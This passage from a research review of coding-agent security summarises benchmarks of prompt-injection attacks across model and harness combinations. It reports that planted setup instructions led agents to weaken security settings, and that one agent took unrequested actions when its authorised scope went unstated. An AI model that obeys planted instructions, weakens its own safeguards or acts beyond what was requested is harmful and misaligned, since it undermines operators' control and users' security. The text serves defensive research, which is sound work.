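Using one model makes it easier to compare settings, but another model might follow fewer of the planted instructions or find more ways around a control. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 cases. The attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 judged that the attacker had achieved their aim, ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%.

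GLM-5.2 alone had rates of 12.6% in the harness Nanobot, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. MiniMax M3 resisted attacks better than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw but worse in Nanobot. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases on seven harnesses, likewise found that changing either the model or the harness substantially changed how well the system contained attacks. An operator therefore can't assume that a percentage measured with GLM-5.2 will hold for another model, even in the same product.

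The trials also used simulated services and planted text that did not adapt to refusals. Real services may offer routes that the simulations lack, and a persistent attacker can keep changing the text. Ten repetitions show how much a model's behaviour varies on one task, but the trials tested most controls on only two tasks. The researchers changed one control at a time, so the results don't show how much protection several controls provide together.

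None of the trials tested server-side template resolution. The researchers prepared every container from a fixed image, and neither a caller nor the model chose its accounts, mounts or privileges. The closest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that attacks succeeded most often in tasks that involved configuring the harness. Planted setup instructions led agents to weaken security settings during work that the user had authorised. This supports keeping such settings out of the model's reach, but they did not compare harnesses with and without this restriction.

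### Research that rarely compares defences

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers had mostly studied isolation and access control separately. None of its five papers on isolation or six on access control compared the two on a shared benchmark. Such a comparison would help operators judge whether a sandbox, an access rule or both would stop a particular attack.

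The review found a similar separation in work on the gap between checking something and using it. Two papers study files or web pages that change after an agent has checked them. Four others study MCP, including tools whose descriptions a client checks once and then keeps trusting. The two groups do not cite each other, although checking again just before use might help with both problems.

The access-control designs in the review rely on someone having written the right policy, and none measures how often people grant too much access by mistake. They also do little about permitted actions that nobody requested. In one study covered by the review, the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the prompt no longer stated what the agent was authorised to do. No attacker was involved, and the agent may have had permission for every action.

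The review's search was not exhaustive, and it bases much of this separation on missing citations and comparisons, so it may have overlooked work that connects these subjects. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* allows a partial comparison of several controls by testing them with the same model and harnesses. But each control has its own tasks, so the results can't show whether a command allowlist would add any protection to a harness that already isolates the network.
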